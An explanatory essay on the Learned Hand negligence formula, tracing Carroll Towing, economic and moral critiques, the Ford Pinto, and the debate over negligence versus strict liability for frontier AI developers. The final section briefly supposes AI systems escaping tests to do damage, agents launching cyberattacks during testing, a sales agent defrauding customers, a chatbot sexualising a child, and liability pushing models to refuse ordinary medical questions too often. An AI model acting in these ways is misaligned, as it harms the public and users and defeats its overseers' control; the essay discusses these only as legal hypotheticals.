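# The Learned Hand formula and AI liability

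## The barge case and the formula

Under the Learned Hand formula, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. The formula is named after Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, who set it out in a 1947 opinion about a sunken barge. Legal economists later built a general theory of careful behaviour on it, and writers on AI now argue over whether a test of this kind can make the companies that build AI careful enough.

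The formula belongs to tort law, which lets people recover money from those who injure them or damage their property. Most accident cases involve negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing (the plaintiff) has to show that the person being sued (the defendant) owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused an actual injury through that failure. Lawyers call the failure "breach", and the formula addresses only this part of the case.

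Some harms instead fall under strict liability, which makes defendants pay for the harm they cause whether or not they took reasonable care. Most US states apply it to dog bites, as the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Suppose a dog slips a sound leash and bites a passer-by. If a reasonable owner would have taken no further care, the owner owes nothing under negligence but owes the cost of the injury under strict liability.

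A defendant who loses pays compensatory damages, which is money meant to cover the plaintiff's loss. Sometimes a court adds punitive damages to punish or deter. The barge case involved only compensatory damages.

### The sinking of the Anna C

On 4 January 1944 the barge Anna C was moored at the end of Pier 52 on Manhattan's North River, loaded with flour owned by the US government. Five more barges were tied to it, extending into the river. The Conners Marine Company, which owned the Anna C, had chartered it to the Pennsylvania Railroad along with the services of an attendant, or "bargee". That afternoon the tug Carroll came to pull a barge out from the next pier, but a line between the two groups of barges blocked its way. A deckhand from Carroll Towing, which owned the tug, and a harbormaster from the Grace Line, which had chartered it, went aboard to release the line. They first adjusted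 the mooring lines until they were satisfied with them. The tug had backed away about seventy-five feet when the Anna C's moorings gave way and all six barges drifted down the river together. The Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom, and it tipped over, spilled the flour and sank.

Two tugs on the scene had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had known it was leaking, but nobody was aboard to notice. The bargee had left at five o'clock the previous evening, twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose, and the court treated his explanation for his absence as a fabrication.

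In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand applied the formula to Conners, the company whose barge had sunk, and not to the careless men from the tug. He did so because a plaintiff's own lack of care reduces what it can recover. The tanker's propeller would have holed the barge even with a bargee on board, since the men from the tug would have ignored any protest he made about the lines. Conners therefore recovered these "collision damages" in full. But a bargee would have gone below, seen the leak and called for the pumps, so Conners had to bear one third of the "sinking damages" itself. Carroll Towing and the Grace Line were liable for a third each.

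To get there Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. His own court had once held a vessel liable after its bargee went ashore for breakfast, and had excused another whose bargee was away from nine in the morning until half past one. Hand's explanation was that an owner's duty depends on three things that change with the time and place: the probability that the barge will break away, the gravity of the injury if she does, and the burden of adequate precautions. "Possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief", he wrote, to put it in algebra. Call the probability P, the injury L and the burden B. The owner is liable if

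B < PL

(Readers who look the case up on Justia, a free legal website, will find the sign backwards, as "B > PL", directly after the words "B is less than L multiplied by P". The Westlaw copy of the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) has it the right way round.)

Hand never assigned numbers to the formula's terms. He observed that the danger rises when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbor where tugs are constantly shifting barges about. But "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and he must go ashore at times. It was wartime, the January days were short, and Conners could have foreseen that somebody would work hastily in the bustle. Hand concluded that it was fair to require a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight unless he had some excuse for being away, and he limited the holding to that. He did not decide whether a bargee also had to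 be aboard at night, and said that if the custom of the harbor was for bargees to sleep ashore, perhaps custom should control. Most of the bargee's twenty-one-hour absence therefore did not count against Conners. The charter apparently provided a bargee from eight to four, which leaves about six hours that did.

### What the letters stand for

B includes spending on equipment and wages, as well as any benefit a person gives up by acting more cautiously. L is the size of the loss if the accident happens.

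Weil reads P as the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of injury. Using the full probability of injury would usually overstate the precaution's benefit, because few precautions eliminate the risk entirely.

If a $900 precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, PL is 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000. B is $900, so skipping the precaution is negligent. If the precaution cost $1,100, skipping it would be reasonable, and the victim would bear the loss if the accident happened. If it cost $900 but only cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.4%, the reduction of 0.6 percentage points would be worth $600, so skipping it would again not be negligent, although the defendant ran the same 1% risk as in the first case.

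### One precaution at a time, or the lowest total cost

In most accidents, as in the harbor, both sides could have taken precautions. The economists Allan Feldman and Jeonghyun Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (2005) that Hand's test differs from the modern one in such cases. On their reading, Hand considered whether the precaution one party failed to take was worth its cost, given what the other party actually did. Modern theorists look for the combination of precautions that minimizes the sum of the injurer's spending on care, the victim's spending on care, and the expected loss that remains. They then judge each party as if the other were already doing its part in that combination.

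In Feldman and Kim's example, a $1,000 loss has a 10% chance of occurring if neither side takes care, so the expected loss is $100. The injurer can remove the risk for $60, and the victim can halve it for $40.

| Injurer spends | Victim spends | Expected loss | Total cost | Negligent, given what the other did | Negligent, given what the other should have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 | Both | Injurer only |
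| $0 | $40 | $50 | $90 | Neither | Injurer only |
| $60 | $0 | $0 | $60 | No accident | No accident |
| $60 | $40 | $0 | $100 | No accident | No accident |

If neither side takes care, the victim is negligent under Hand's approach, because the victim could have spent $40 to save $50. Under the modern approach the victim is not negligent, because the cheapest arrangement is for the injurer to spend $60, after which the victim's $40 would save nothing. The two approaches also differ if only the victim takes care. The injurer's $60 would then save only $50 more, so the injurer is not negligent under Hand's approach but is negligent under the modern one.

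Hand found both sides at fault for the sinking, a result the modern test could not have produced under Feldman and Kim's model of the case. He also reasoned that Conners should have expected other people to be careless and guarded against it. Both points are decent evidence for Feldman and Kim's reading, but they come from a single opinion in which Hand assumed the tug was negligent and never compared total costs.

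The difference matters because Hand's version can leave both sides careless. An example with invented figures shows how this happens in Feldman and Kim's model. Careful mooring costs the tug owner $80 and prevents both the collision and the sinking. A bargee costs the barge owner $60 and prevents only the sinking. Without either precaution, the expected loss is $10 from collision and $100 from sinking. The cheapest outcome is careless mooring with a bargee on board, for a total of $70. But if both sides skip their precautions, a court finds both negligent and splits the sinking loss between them. The barge owner then expects to pay $50. Hiring a bargee would raise that to $70, because the tug owner would no longer be at fault and the barge owner would bear the collision loss as well as the bargee's cost. The tug owner expects to pay $60, which is less than the $80 cost of careful mooring.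 Neither has any reason to change, and the total is $110. Feldman and Kim also find cases in which the cheapest arrangement has no bargee on the Anna C at all.

### Posner's theory and Hand's doubts

Richard Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago and later a federal judge, did the most to turn the formula into a theory. Jotwell's *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both?* sets out two claims that he made from his 1972 article *A Theory of Negligence* onward. He argued that the formula describes how judges and juries actually understand negligence, and that it is a good rule because it minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents.

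The second claim rests on incentives. Suppose courts make a company pay whenever it skips a precaution for which B is less than PL. A company that cares only about its own money will buy the $900 precaution to avoid $1,000 of expected liability, but not the $1,100 one, because it owes nothing for skipping that. These choices also cost society the least, and they don't require judges to run the company or managers to care about the victims. In support of the first claim, Posner and his co-author William Landes wrote that Hand had only made explicit "what had long been the implicit meaning of negligence".

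Hand himself doubted that the formula's terms could be measured. Two years after the barge case, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, which involved a passenger whose driver had skidded on ice, Hand (1949) restated the formula as C = P × D, where C is care, P is the probability of injury and D is the possible injuries. He wrote that care is the only one of the three that can ever be measured, and often even it cannot be. In his view, nobody can estimate even roughly how bad the injuries will be. Statistics might in theory give the probability, but they are never available, and the probability varies with the severity of the injury anyway. He called all attempts to quantify these factors "illusory", and useful, if at all, only for directing attention to whichever factor decides the case.

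Hand then used the equation in that way. The passenger had to prove "gross" negligence, which Hand thought differed from ordinary negligence only in involving a higher risk. So he considered only the probability, thought the chance of the truck leaving the road was slight, and ruled for the driver.

The legal philosopher Gregory Keating also points to an earlier opinion, *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), in which Hand said that judging due care involves a "choice between incommensurables". Keating concludes from this in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* (2015) that the economic reading is Posner's, not Hand's. That seems right, since one can take B, P and L as a list of what matters without believing that all three convert into dollars.

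### Do courts use it?

Posner's claim about what courts actually do has drawn heavy criticism. The most thorough comes from Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*. Wright found that American courts cited *Carroll Towing* about 150 times from 1947 to July 2002, including once, in passing, in the Supreme Court. Federal appeals courts made 57 of those citations. Posner's own court made 25 of the 57 after he joined it, almost all in opinions by Posner or his like-minded colleague Frank Easterbrook. Standard jury instructions almost never include a test like Hand's. Hand himself mentioned the test in eleven opinions between 1938 and 1949, but on Wright's reading it did not settle the question of negligence in any of them.

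Wright makes the same charge against Posner's opinions, but not everyone reads them that way. In a 1987 case, Posner refused to hold a hotel liable after an intruder came through an unlocked door and assaulted a guest. The book chapter *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc* (2020) treats the decision as a model application of the formula. Even with correct arithmetic, though, the formula can give the wrong verdict if L is too low. In an imagined dissent included in the chapter, Hannah Brenner Johnson objects that courts often undervalue the loss in cases of sexual violence.

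Citation counts can miss uses of the formula, since a judge can weigh costs against risks without citing the barge case. Keating agrees that juries never hear the formula but thinks it is easy to find in appellate cases, "either by name or in fact". He thinks it fits best where a business repeats a risky practice and has time to think about it. In his view, its great achievement was giving courts a standard for judging an industry's customs, which nineteenth-century judges had often treated as the standard. The barge opinion is an awkward example of this, because Hand left open whether custom should control at night. Wright answers that studies of the cases find little implicit use of the test either.

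Juries usually decide whether a defendant was careless, so it matters how ordinary people reason. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, ran five experiments in which 1,046 people read simple cases that spelled out B, P and L in plain language. They judged defendants more harshly when B was less than PL. But they also grew harsher as PL rose, and especially as P rose, whether or not B was less than PL. This persisted even when Jaeger told them what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. People seem to do some balancing but give risk more weight than the formula does.

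Real jurors seldom get the information that Jaeger's participants had. Weil reports that the most common objection to drafts of his article on the formula was that courts do not really apply it, since judges and juries rarely have the numbers. He largely agrees, writing that estimating B, P and L is often infeasible "even in crude terms". But he argues that the formula is a "crystallization of the ideal" behind the vaguer tests. A reasonable person would not be much more cautious about risks to others than about risks to herself, and she would not spend more on protecting herself than the harm she expected to avoid. A jury that considers what a reasonable person would have done is therefore roughly comparing B with PL, whatever words the judge uses.

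Wright would not accept that this is the ideal. He argues that most people think it unjust to put others at substantial risk for one's own gain, even when the gain exceeds the expected loss, and Jaeger's results give him some support. But Weil's reply does not help the formula's defenders either, because if "reasonable care" is a rough version of B < PL, any flaw in the formula is also a flaw in much of ordinary negligence law, even in courts unfamiliar with the formula.

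## What the formula leaves out

Weil accepts efficiency as the goal of negligence law but argues that the formula fails to achieve it. His article, in volume 75 of the *South Carolina Law Review* (2023), deals mainly with harm to third parties, such as pedestrians, who have no dealings with the person who injures them. He argues that people who are liable only when they are careless do too many risky things and choose needlessly dangerous ways of doing them. He also thinks that courts' mistakes distort how much care people take.

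### Harm that careful people don't pay for

Most activities stay somewhat dangerous even after people take every precaution worth taking. A careful driver still sometimes hits a pedestrian, and under negligence the pedestrian bears that loss. The remaining risk is an externality, a cost to others that the driver can ignore when deciding whether to make the trip. Suppose a trip is worth 20 cents more to a driver than it costs her, but creates 30 cents of expected harm to pedestrians even if she drives carefully. She will go, although the trip makes society 10 cents worse off. Under strict liability she would expect to pay the 30 cents, so she would stay home.

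Economists distinguish how carefully someone drives from how much they drive, which they call the activity level. In principle, a court could treat staying at home as a precaution and compare its burden with PL. Courts don't do this, and Weil thinks they would struggle to, because they would have to work out what the trip was worth to that particular driver. He compares strict liability to a carbon tax, which makes people take account of climate damage without officials having to judge whether each journey was worthwhile.

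Posner and Landes accept that negligence has this gap. One of their model applications of the formula is *Nussbaum v. Lacapo* (1970), in which a golfer's ball left the course and hit the plaintiff. The chance of injuring anyone was very low and even professionals sometimes slice a shot, so the golfer was not negligent. Weil doesn't dispute that result under the formula, but he asks why golfers should ignore such injuries when deciding how many rounds to play, and why course owners should ignore them when deciding whether to build another.

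Negligence can also lead to too little activity. Weil takes an example from Gilo and Guttel's *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* (2009), in which a factory can end its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. At low output, the factory makes $1,000 and does $110 of harm to nearby residents. At high output, it makes $1,100 and does $130 of harm.

| Output | Raises smokestack | Harm to residents | Factory keeps under negligence | Factory keeps under strict liability (also society's net gain) |
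|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | $110 | $1,000 | $890 |
| Low | Yes | $0 | $880 | $880 |
| High | No | $130 | $970 | $970 |
| High | Yes | $0 | $980 | $980 |

At low output the smokestack costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the factory can go without it and owe nothing, but at high output going without it would be negligent. The factory therefore stays small to keep $1,000 instead of $980, and society loses $90. The same problem arises over a range of profits. With these costs, expanding benefits society if it adds more than $10 of profit, but under negligence the factory will expand only if it adds more than $120. The example does depend on the precaution costing about as much for a small operation as for a large one.

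Abraham (2009), in *Insufficient Analysis of Insufficient Activity*, summarized Gilo and Guttel's remedy as imposing liability for failing to take precautions, even ones that cost more than they save, whenever the threat of liability would remove the reason to stay small. The small factory would then keep only $890, so it would expand and raise the smokestack. Abraham praised the insight. Grady (2009), in *Another Theory of Insufficient Activity Levels*, agreed that the problem is central to negligence but disagreed about how it arises.

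### SUVs and compact cars

People also choose between more and less dangerous ways of doing the same thing. They can travel by SUV, compact car or bicycle, and they can own a rottweiler or a poodle. Heavier vehicles are more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit, but courts don't treat driving one as negligent in itself. Weil agrees that they shouldn't, since for many drivers the benefits exceed the harm. Posner saw the same difficulty with whole industries. He wrote that canals might be nearly as cheap as railways and much safer, and that the formula "followed literally" would require courts to compare the two, but he did not expect them to try.

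Courts could still steer people indirectly by demanding more care from those who choose the more dangerous option, since a larger PL justifies a larger B. Courts hardly do this with drivers, whom the law expects to stay sober, stop at red lights and put their phones away whatever they drive. Even if courts adjusted the standard of care perfectly, Weil shows that the result would depend on how quickly precautions reduce the risk.

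Suppose each $100 of precaution cuts the remaining probability of injury by 1%, so that P = 0.99^(B/100). Another $100 is worth spending as long as 1% of the expected harm, PL, is more than $100, so the formula requires precautions until the expected harm has fallen to $10,000. That takes about $6,900 for a $20,000 injury and about $16,000 for a $50,000 one. Other people face $10,000 of expected harm in both cases, so whoever picks the more dangerous option pays the full extra cost, about $9,100 in precautions.

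Now suppose that later spending achieves much less, so that P = 1/√(1 + B/100). For a $341 injury, the formula requires $100 of precaution and leaves $241 of expected harm. For a $6,795 injury, it requires $1,000 and leaves $2,049. Choosing the more dangerous option therefore costs the injurer an extra $900 in precaution and adds about $1,800 to the expected harm to everyone else. Weil doesn't insist that real precautions follow this curve, but he argues that the first curve is a special case and that with most others, the person choosing the riskier option passes part of the extra cost to strangers.

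Collisions between vehicles make this worse, because heavier vehicles protect their own occupants. If neither driver was negligent, each bears the cost of their own injuries, so a driver can reduce her expected losses by buying a heavier vehicle, which makes the road more dangerous for everyone else.

Weil presents the argument about riskier options as his own contribution. It is close to the argument about activity levels, since the SUV driver and the person who drives too often both ignore the harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. But it matters in practice, because buying a smaller car is often much easier than giving up driving.

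### When courts make mistakes

These problems would arise even if courts applied the formula perfectly. Weil argues that courts' mistakes also lead people to take the wrong amount of care. His example is the $900 precaution described earlier, which prevents $1,000 of expected harm. A company that skips it pays only if a court finds it negligent. If the chance of that is q, the company expects to pay $1,000 × q, so it will buy the precaution only if q is above 90%. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to be that accurate, and Posner himself conceded that negligence produces "at best, crude approximations" of the efficient result.

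The arithmetic is right, but the 90% figure is high because the $900 precaution costs almost as much as the $1,000 expected loss it would prevent. For a precaution to be worth it to the company, the chance of liability has to exceed B divided by PL, so a $200 precaution against the same risk would need only a 20% chance. When the company skips the $900 precaution, society is only $100 worse off. Courts' errors are therefore most likely to discourage precautions that were barely worth taking, although the losses could add up over many such cases.

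The example also assumes that the precaution removes the risk, so a careful company has nothing to be sued for. Usually some risk remains. Extra care then also benefits the company by making a court less likely to find negligence if an accident happens. This is why Weil can also say, without contradiction, that small errors lead to too much care.

A hypothetical example shows both effects. A company has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 injury. One precaution costs $900 and cuts the chance to 1%. A second costs $200 and cuts the chance further, to 0.9%. That saves only $100 of expected harm, so the company should skip the second precaution.

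| Precautions taken | Cost of care | Expected harm | Chance of liability if someone is hurt | Total cost to the company | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000 | 80% | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| The $900 one | $900 | $1,000 | 30% | $1,200 | $1,900 |
| Both | $1,100 | $900 | 5% | $1,145 | $2,000 |

The company takes both precautions. It buys the $900 one although a court would hold the company liable for skipping it only 80% of the time, well short of 90%. It then wastes $200 on the other precaution because this cuts its expected liability from $300 to $45.

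Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out which effect wins. Let H be the expected harm and F the chance that a court will hold the person liable, and let H′ and F′ be how fast each rises as the person becomes more careless. Starting from the efficient level of care, the gain from being slightly more careless is

(1 − F) × H′ − F′ × H

The first term is the extra harm that the person expects not to pay for. The second reflects the greater chance of having to pay for all of the harm. If the total is positive, people take too little care, and if it is negative, they take too much. When courts' errors are small, the standards they apply vary little, so a little extra care greatly reduces the chance of liability and the second term tends to outweigh the first. When the errors are large, the same extra care reduces that chance by less.

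The second term disappears if negligent defendants pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, explains this with an example from the legal scholar Kahan. A ten-foot fence around a cricket ground is efficient, but courts mistakenly require eleven feet. An owner with a ten-foot fence pays only for injuries from balls that fly between ten and eleven feet high, since a higher ball would have cleared the required fence too. Paying for those injuries costs less than adding a foot of fence, so the owner leaves it at ten. It is much harder to say which injuries a speeding driver would have avoided by driving more slowly, and courts often make the driver pay for all of them.

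Schwartz also found no evidence on how often courts make such errors or how people respond to them. So Weil is right that errors distort care, but theory alone can't show whether they make people too careless or too careful overall. Strict liability avoids this problem because courts don't have to decide how much care was enough. A person who pays for all the harm they cause has no reason to spend more on care than it saves in harm.

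### Victims who could have stayed away

Landes and Posner reply that strict liability has a matching flaw, because victims also choose how much to expose themselves to danger. Posner's favourite example is a farmer who plants crops beside a railway whose engines throw sparks. If the railway has to pay for every burned crop, the farmer has no reason to plant further away. Courts can deny compensation to a careless farmer, but a careful farmer who grows too much beside the track would still recover in full.

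Weil accepts the point but adds that no rule can make both sides bear the whole loss, so he proposes sharing it. If only one side was negligent, that side would bear the loss, and if both were, they would split it as they do now. If neither was, a jury would divide the loss according to which side could have avoided it more cheaply. He calls this "comparative causal responsibility". When a careful SUV driver hits a careful pedestrian in a city crosswalk, the driver would pay most of the loss, since she could have driven a lighter car. A pedestrian walking along the shoulder of a highway would bear more of it.

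If the jury had no basis for dividing the loss, it would split it equally. Each side would then be willing to spend up to half the expected loss to avoid it. Weil argues that this usually beats leaving one side with the full incentive and the other with almost none, because each side's first few precautions tend to do the most good. He would apply the scheme only between strangers and keep negligence for customers and workers, who can often get a lower price or a higher wage in return for accepting a risk.

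Weil's scheme is hard to reconcile with his complaint that courts can't judge what a car trip is worth to the driver, because juries would have to ask whether the trip was necessary and what the alternatives would have cost. He answers that even a rough guess can hardly be worse than always leaving the loss with the victim. This argument is persuasive when the victims are bystanders who could have done little to protect themselves. But the scheme could also bring more lawsuits, and Weil leaves open the empirical question of whether their cost would outweigh the benefits.

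### Many small burdens and one large loss

Everyone in this debate so far wants to minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions. In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Atiq (2026) objects to adding everyone's costs together. In one of his examples, a company could spend $1,001 to remove a 10% risk of a $10,000 loss to a town's only resident. The expected loss is $1,000, so under the usual formula the company may skip the precaution. But its 100 shareholders would each pay only $10.01 for the precaution, while the resident alone bears the $1,000 expected loss.

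In a contrasting example, Kima sells envelopes to 1,000,001 people, each of whom has a 1% chance of a paper cut that costs $1. She could prevent the cuts by spending $10,000 of her own money. The total expected harm is $10,000.01, so she is negligent under the usual formula if she doesn't, even though each buyer's expected loss is only one cent.

Atiq would have the court first compare the largest burden any one person would bear with the largest expected loss any one person faces. If one is much larger, that side wins. If the two are close, the court moves on to the next pair, and it compares totals only if every pair is close. The resident wins in the first example and Kima in the second. Simons (2007) likewise rejects forms of utilitarianism that add up losses across people without limit.

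Atiq supports the verdict for the resident by imagining a shareholder who has to choose a policy before learning whether he will be a shareholder or the resident. This argument doesn't quite work, because with an equal chance of being any of the 101 people, he would expect to lose $9.91 if the company takes the precaution and $9.90 if it doesn't. He would prefer the precaution only if he especially disliked large losses, and Atiq's examples assume that people don't.

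The method could also become very demanding. A company with a million shareholders could have to spend $1 million to spare one resident $1,000 of expected loss, since each shareholder would pay only a dollar. Atiq suggests tolerating wider gaps between individuals when the difference in totals is large. That would help, but he doesn't say how wide the gaps could be, and much of the answer depends on that.

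### Leaving out the cost of precautions

The English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) contains a more radical alternative. A ball from a nearby cricket ground had hit a woman just outside her home. Lord Reid, one of the judges, considered how likely such an accident was (P) and how serious it might be (L), but he refused to consider how hard it would be to prevent (B). If people couldn't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he said, it "should not be played there at all". The woman still lost, because he thought the risk was extremely small.

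The golfer in *Nussbaum* would probably have won under Reid's test too, for the same reason. The two approaches differ when a risk is substantial and expensive to remove, because only the formula allows the expense to excuse the defendant. Weil doubts that Reid's test has any advantage over strict liability when the victim was not at fault, since people hurt by small risks still go uncompensated.

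Stein (2017) argues that courts already refuse to count some benefits. On his account, they use the Hand formula only when the risky activity benefits the public. When the benefit is private, they protect the victim even if the activity has a higher monetary value than the victim's safety.

The best-known clash between this kind of thinking and the formula involved the Ford Pinto, a small car from the early 1970s. Its fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a collision at 20 to 30 miles per hour could rupture it. Lilly Gray died when her Pinto exploded after a rear-end collision, and her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered burns over 90 percent of his body. The jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

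*Risk-Utility Analysis and the Learned Hand Formula* (White, 1990) opens with an appeals court's complaint that Ford had put off a cheap repair after a "cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". The court saw this as "callous indifference to public safety". White compares this with a 1982 opinion from Posner's court that praised Hand's formula as "a valuable aid to clear thinking". To explain the difference, White argues that weighing costs against benefits is a neutral technique, but whoever uses it has to make moral choices about what to count, and judges often hide those choices.

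The famous figures come from a document that Ford prepared to oppose a federal safety rule. It put the cost of safer fuel systems at $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in total, and the benefit at $49.5 million. Nearly all of the benefit came from preventing 180 deaths, at $200,000 each, and 180 serious burns, at $67,000 each. The $200,000 figure came from the government. The document covered vehicles across the industry and dealt with rollovers. Ford did not use it to decide against strengthening the Pinto's tank, though people often describe it that way.

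Keating would reject the calculation whatever the figures, because he thinks negligence law gives people's physical safety special weight and doesn't let companies trade it against costs at a fixed rate. Atiq thinks Ford erred by comparing only totals. Raising the value of a life to $1 million, to reflect a victim as young as Grimshaw, brings the expected loss per car to about $17.50, more than the $11 repair. He adds that the most exposed drivers faced a much larger risk than that average, while Ford could have spread the $11 among buyers and shareholders. But valuing all 180 lives at $1 million would also have raised the total benefit to about $192 million. Ford would then have failed the ordinary formula too, so the verdict may only show that Ford's value for L was too low.

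## Negligence or strict liability for AI developers

Ford's document gave a number for every term of the formula. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) can't do that for the worst harms people fear from such a model, because nothing like them has happened yet.

### B, P and L for a frontier model

For an AI developer, B is the cost of more testing, closer monitoring, a later release or a less capable product. L might be the damage from a cyberattack on a power grid or from an engineered disease. P is again how much the precaution would reduce the risk.

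Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and delaying its release for more safety work would halve that chance but cost the developer $200 million. The delay would cut the risk by half a percentage point, so PL is 0.005 × $50 billion, or $250 million. That is more than the delay would cost, so skipping it is a breach. The same is true for any starting risk above 0.8%. If the starting risk were 0.5%, halving it would reduce the expected harm by only $125 million, and the developer could reasonably skip the delay.

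Nobody can measure such a risk that finely. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) recounts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could do so. Such test results are a reason to raise P, but they don't determine its value, which also depends on how many people would try and what else would stop them. A jury would have to choose a value for P after the disaster, when even a small risk can look obvious.

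### Weil's argument for strict liability

The current dispute began in 2024 in *Lawfare*, an online publication about law and national security. Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law could help control frontier AI but could not replace regulation. Weil replied with "Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance". Ramakrishnan and Weil have since made their cases at greater length, Weil in "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", a retitled paper forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

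Weil objects to negligence because plaintiffs must name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the harm. But a developer might take every known precaution and still release a dangerous model. The only sure way to prevent the harm would then have been not to build or deploy the model, which current law does not count as a precaution.

Suppose the release in the example would earn the developer $400 million before the cost of the delay. The developer delays, as the formula requires, and still makes $200 million. But the remaining 0.5% risk amounts to $250 million of expected harm to others, so the release, like the careful driver's trip, leaves society worse off, in this case by $50 million. Under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $50 million, assuming it could pay for the harm, and would not release the model.

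Weil argues that courts could hold developers strictly liable by classing frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. The American Law Institute sets out the test in its Third Restatement, a summary of tort law that courts often follow. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting is the standard example. Comparing frontier AI to blasting is somewhat persuasive while only a handful of companies build frontier models and none of them knows how to remove the risk.

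Strict liability would also spare the jury from choosing between risk estimates of 1% and 0.5%, but the developer would still have to estimate the risk when deciding whether to delay release. A developer who believed it was only 0.1% would expect the delay to save $25 million in liability at a cost of $200 million, and would release the model at once. Relying on the developer's estimate is an improvement because the company knows the most about the model, but the company also has the most to gain from underestimating the risk.

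### Misuse and benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reservations, mainly because general-purpose models have so many uses. Most proposals for strict liability predate these models and concern narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, whose makers can more easily foresee how people might misuse them.

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. In another, a university takes a sound model, carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and gets a patient's diagnosis wrong. Under a general rule of strict liability, the original developer would pay in both cases. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would accept that, and that developers would struggle to insure against such a wide range of misuse.

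These examples count against strict liability for everything a model does, but Weil's argument doesn't require liability that broad. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, and cites Weil and another law scholar, Renee Henson, for that approach. Such capabilities would include designing a new pathogen but not teaching someone to program.

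His objection about benefits applies even to the narrower rule. Developers aren't paid for all the good their models do, so if they have to pay for all the harm, they may hold back models worth having. In the example, suppose the release would also bring $300 million in benefits to people who pay the developer nothing.

| | No benefit to outsiders | $300 million benefit to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
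| Developer's gain from release under negligence | $200 million | $200 million |
| Developer's gain from release under strict liability | −$50 million | −$50 million |
| Society's gain from release | −$50 million | $250 million |

Strict liability leads to the right decision in the first column, and negligence does in the second. Which rule is better here depends on whether the outside benefits exceed $50 million, and an estimate of those benefits would be as rough as an estimate of P.

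A court applying the formula could also count outsiders' benefits when it judges the delay. If waiting would cost outsiders $60 million on top of the developer's $200 million, B would be $260 million. That is more than PL, so skipping the delay would not be a breach.

Weil answered in his *Lawfare* article that governments should reward such benefits directly with grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decisions about particular answers. For example, people may ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often, however large its grant. Only a subsidy for giving useful answers would offset this, and he doubts that any government could run one.

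That reply is convincing when the same answer helps most people and harms a few, but much weaker when a model escapes from a test and does damage. Better containment might slow research, but it doesn't deny anyone a useful answer. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for such accidents than for misuse by customers.

### What counts as abnormally dangerous

Ramakrishnan also sees obstacles in existing law. Courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. According to a comment in the Restatement, the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale. A developer whose customer launches a cyberattack looks more like the gun seller than the blaster. If the developer's own agents launch the attack during testing, the comparison with blasting is much closer.

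The requirement that the activity be uncommon may become harder to meet as more companies learn to build such models. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within eighteen months. If he is right, the legal argument for strict liability could weaken as dangerous capabilities spread.

A legislature could remove both obstacles, but it would have to define the dangerous capabilities. The ability to carry out a cyberattack that could kill thousands of people seems an obvious example. Ramakrishnan asks whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would also count. He thinks the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh how much harm each ability is likely to cause, which courts already do under negligence.

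A workable definition may still be possible. Legislators in California and New York have already required frontier developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse. But a rough definition may be good enough for a disclosure rule and still lead to years of litigation if it determines who pays for a disaster.

Ramakrishnan also worries about how strict liability would treat models that can hack. Once many models have this ability, releasing one more might help defenders more than attackers. The developer would still have to pay for the extra attacks, and would get no credit for the attacks the model helped defenders prevent.

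### Harm without a sale

Negligence can cover harm that a developer causes without selling anything. Frontier companies use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research, and a model might do damage before customers see it. Thieves might also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because the developer guarded them badly. Product liability, the law for defective products, generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so Ramakrishnan expects it not to cover these cases.

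This is a good reason to prefer negligence to product liability, but a weaker reason to prefer it to Weil's proposal, because a court or legislature could class the training and internal use of a dangerous model as abnormally dangerous too.

Negligence also leaves a gap because developers usually have no duty to take care against purely financial or emotional harm. If a company's carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations, the victim may have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to cases in which a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

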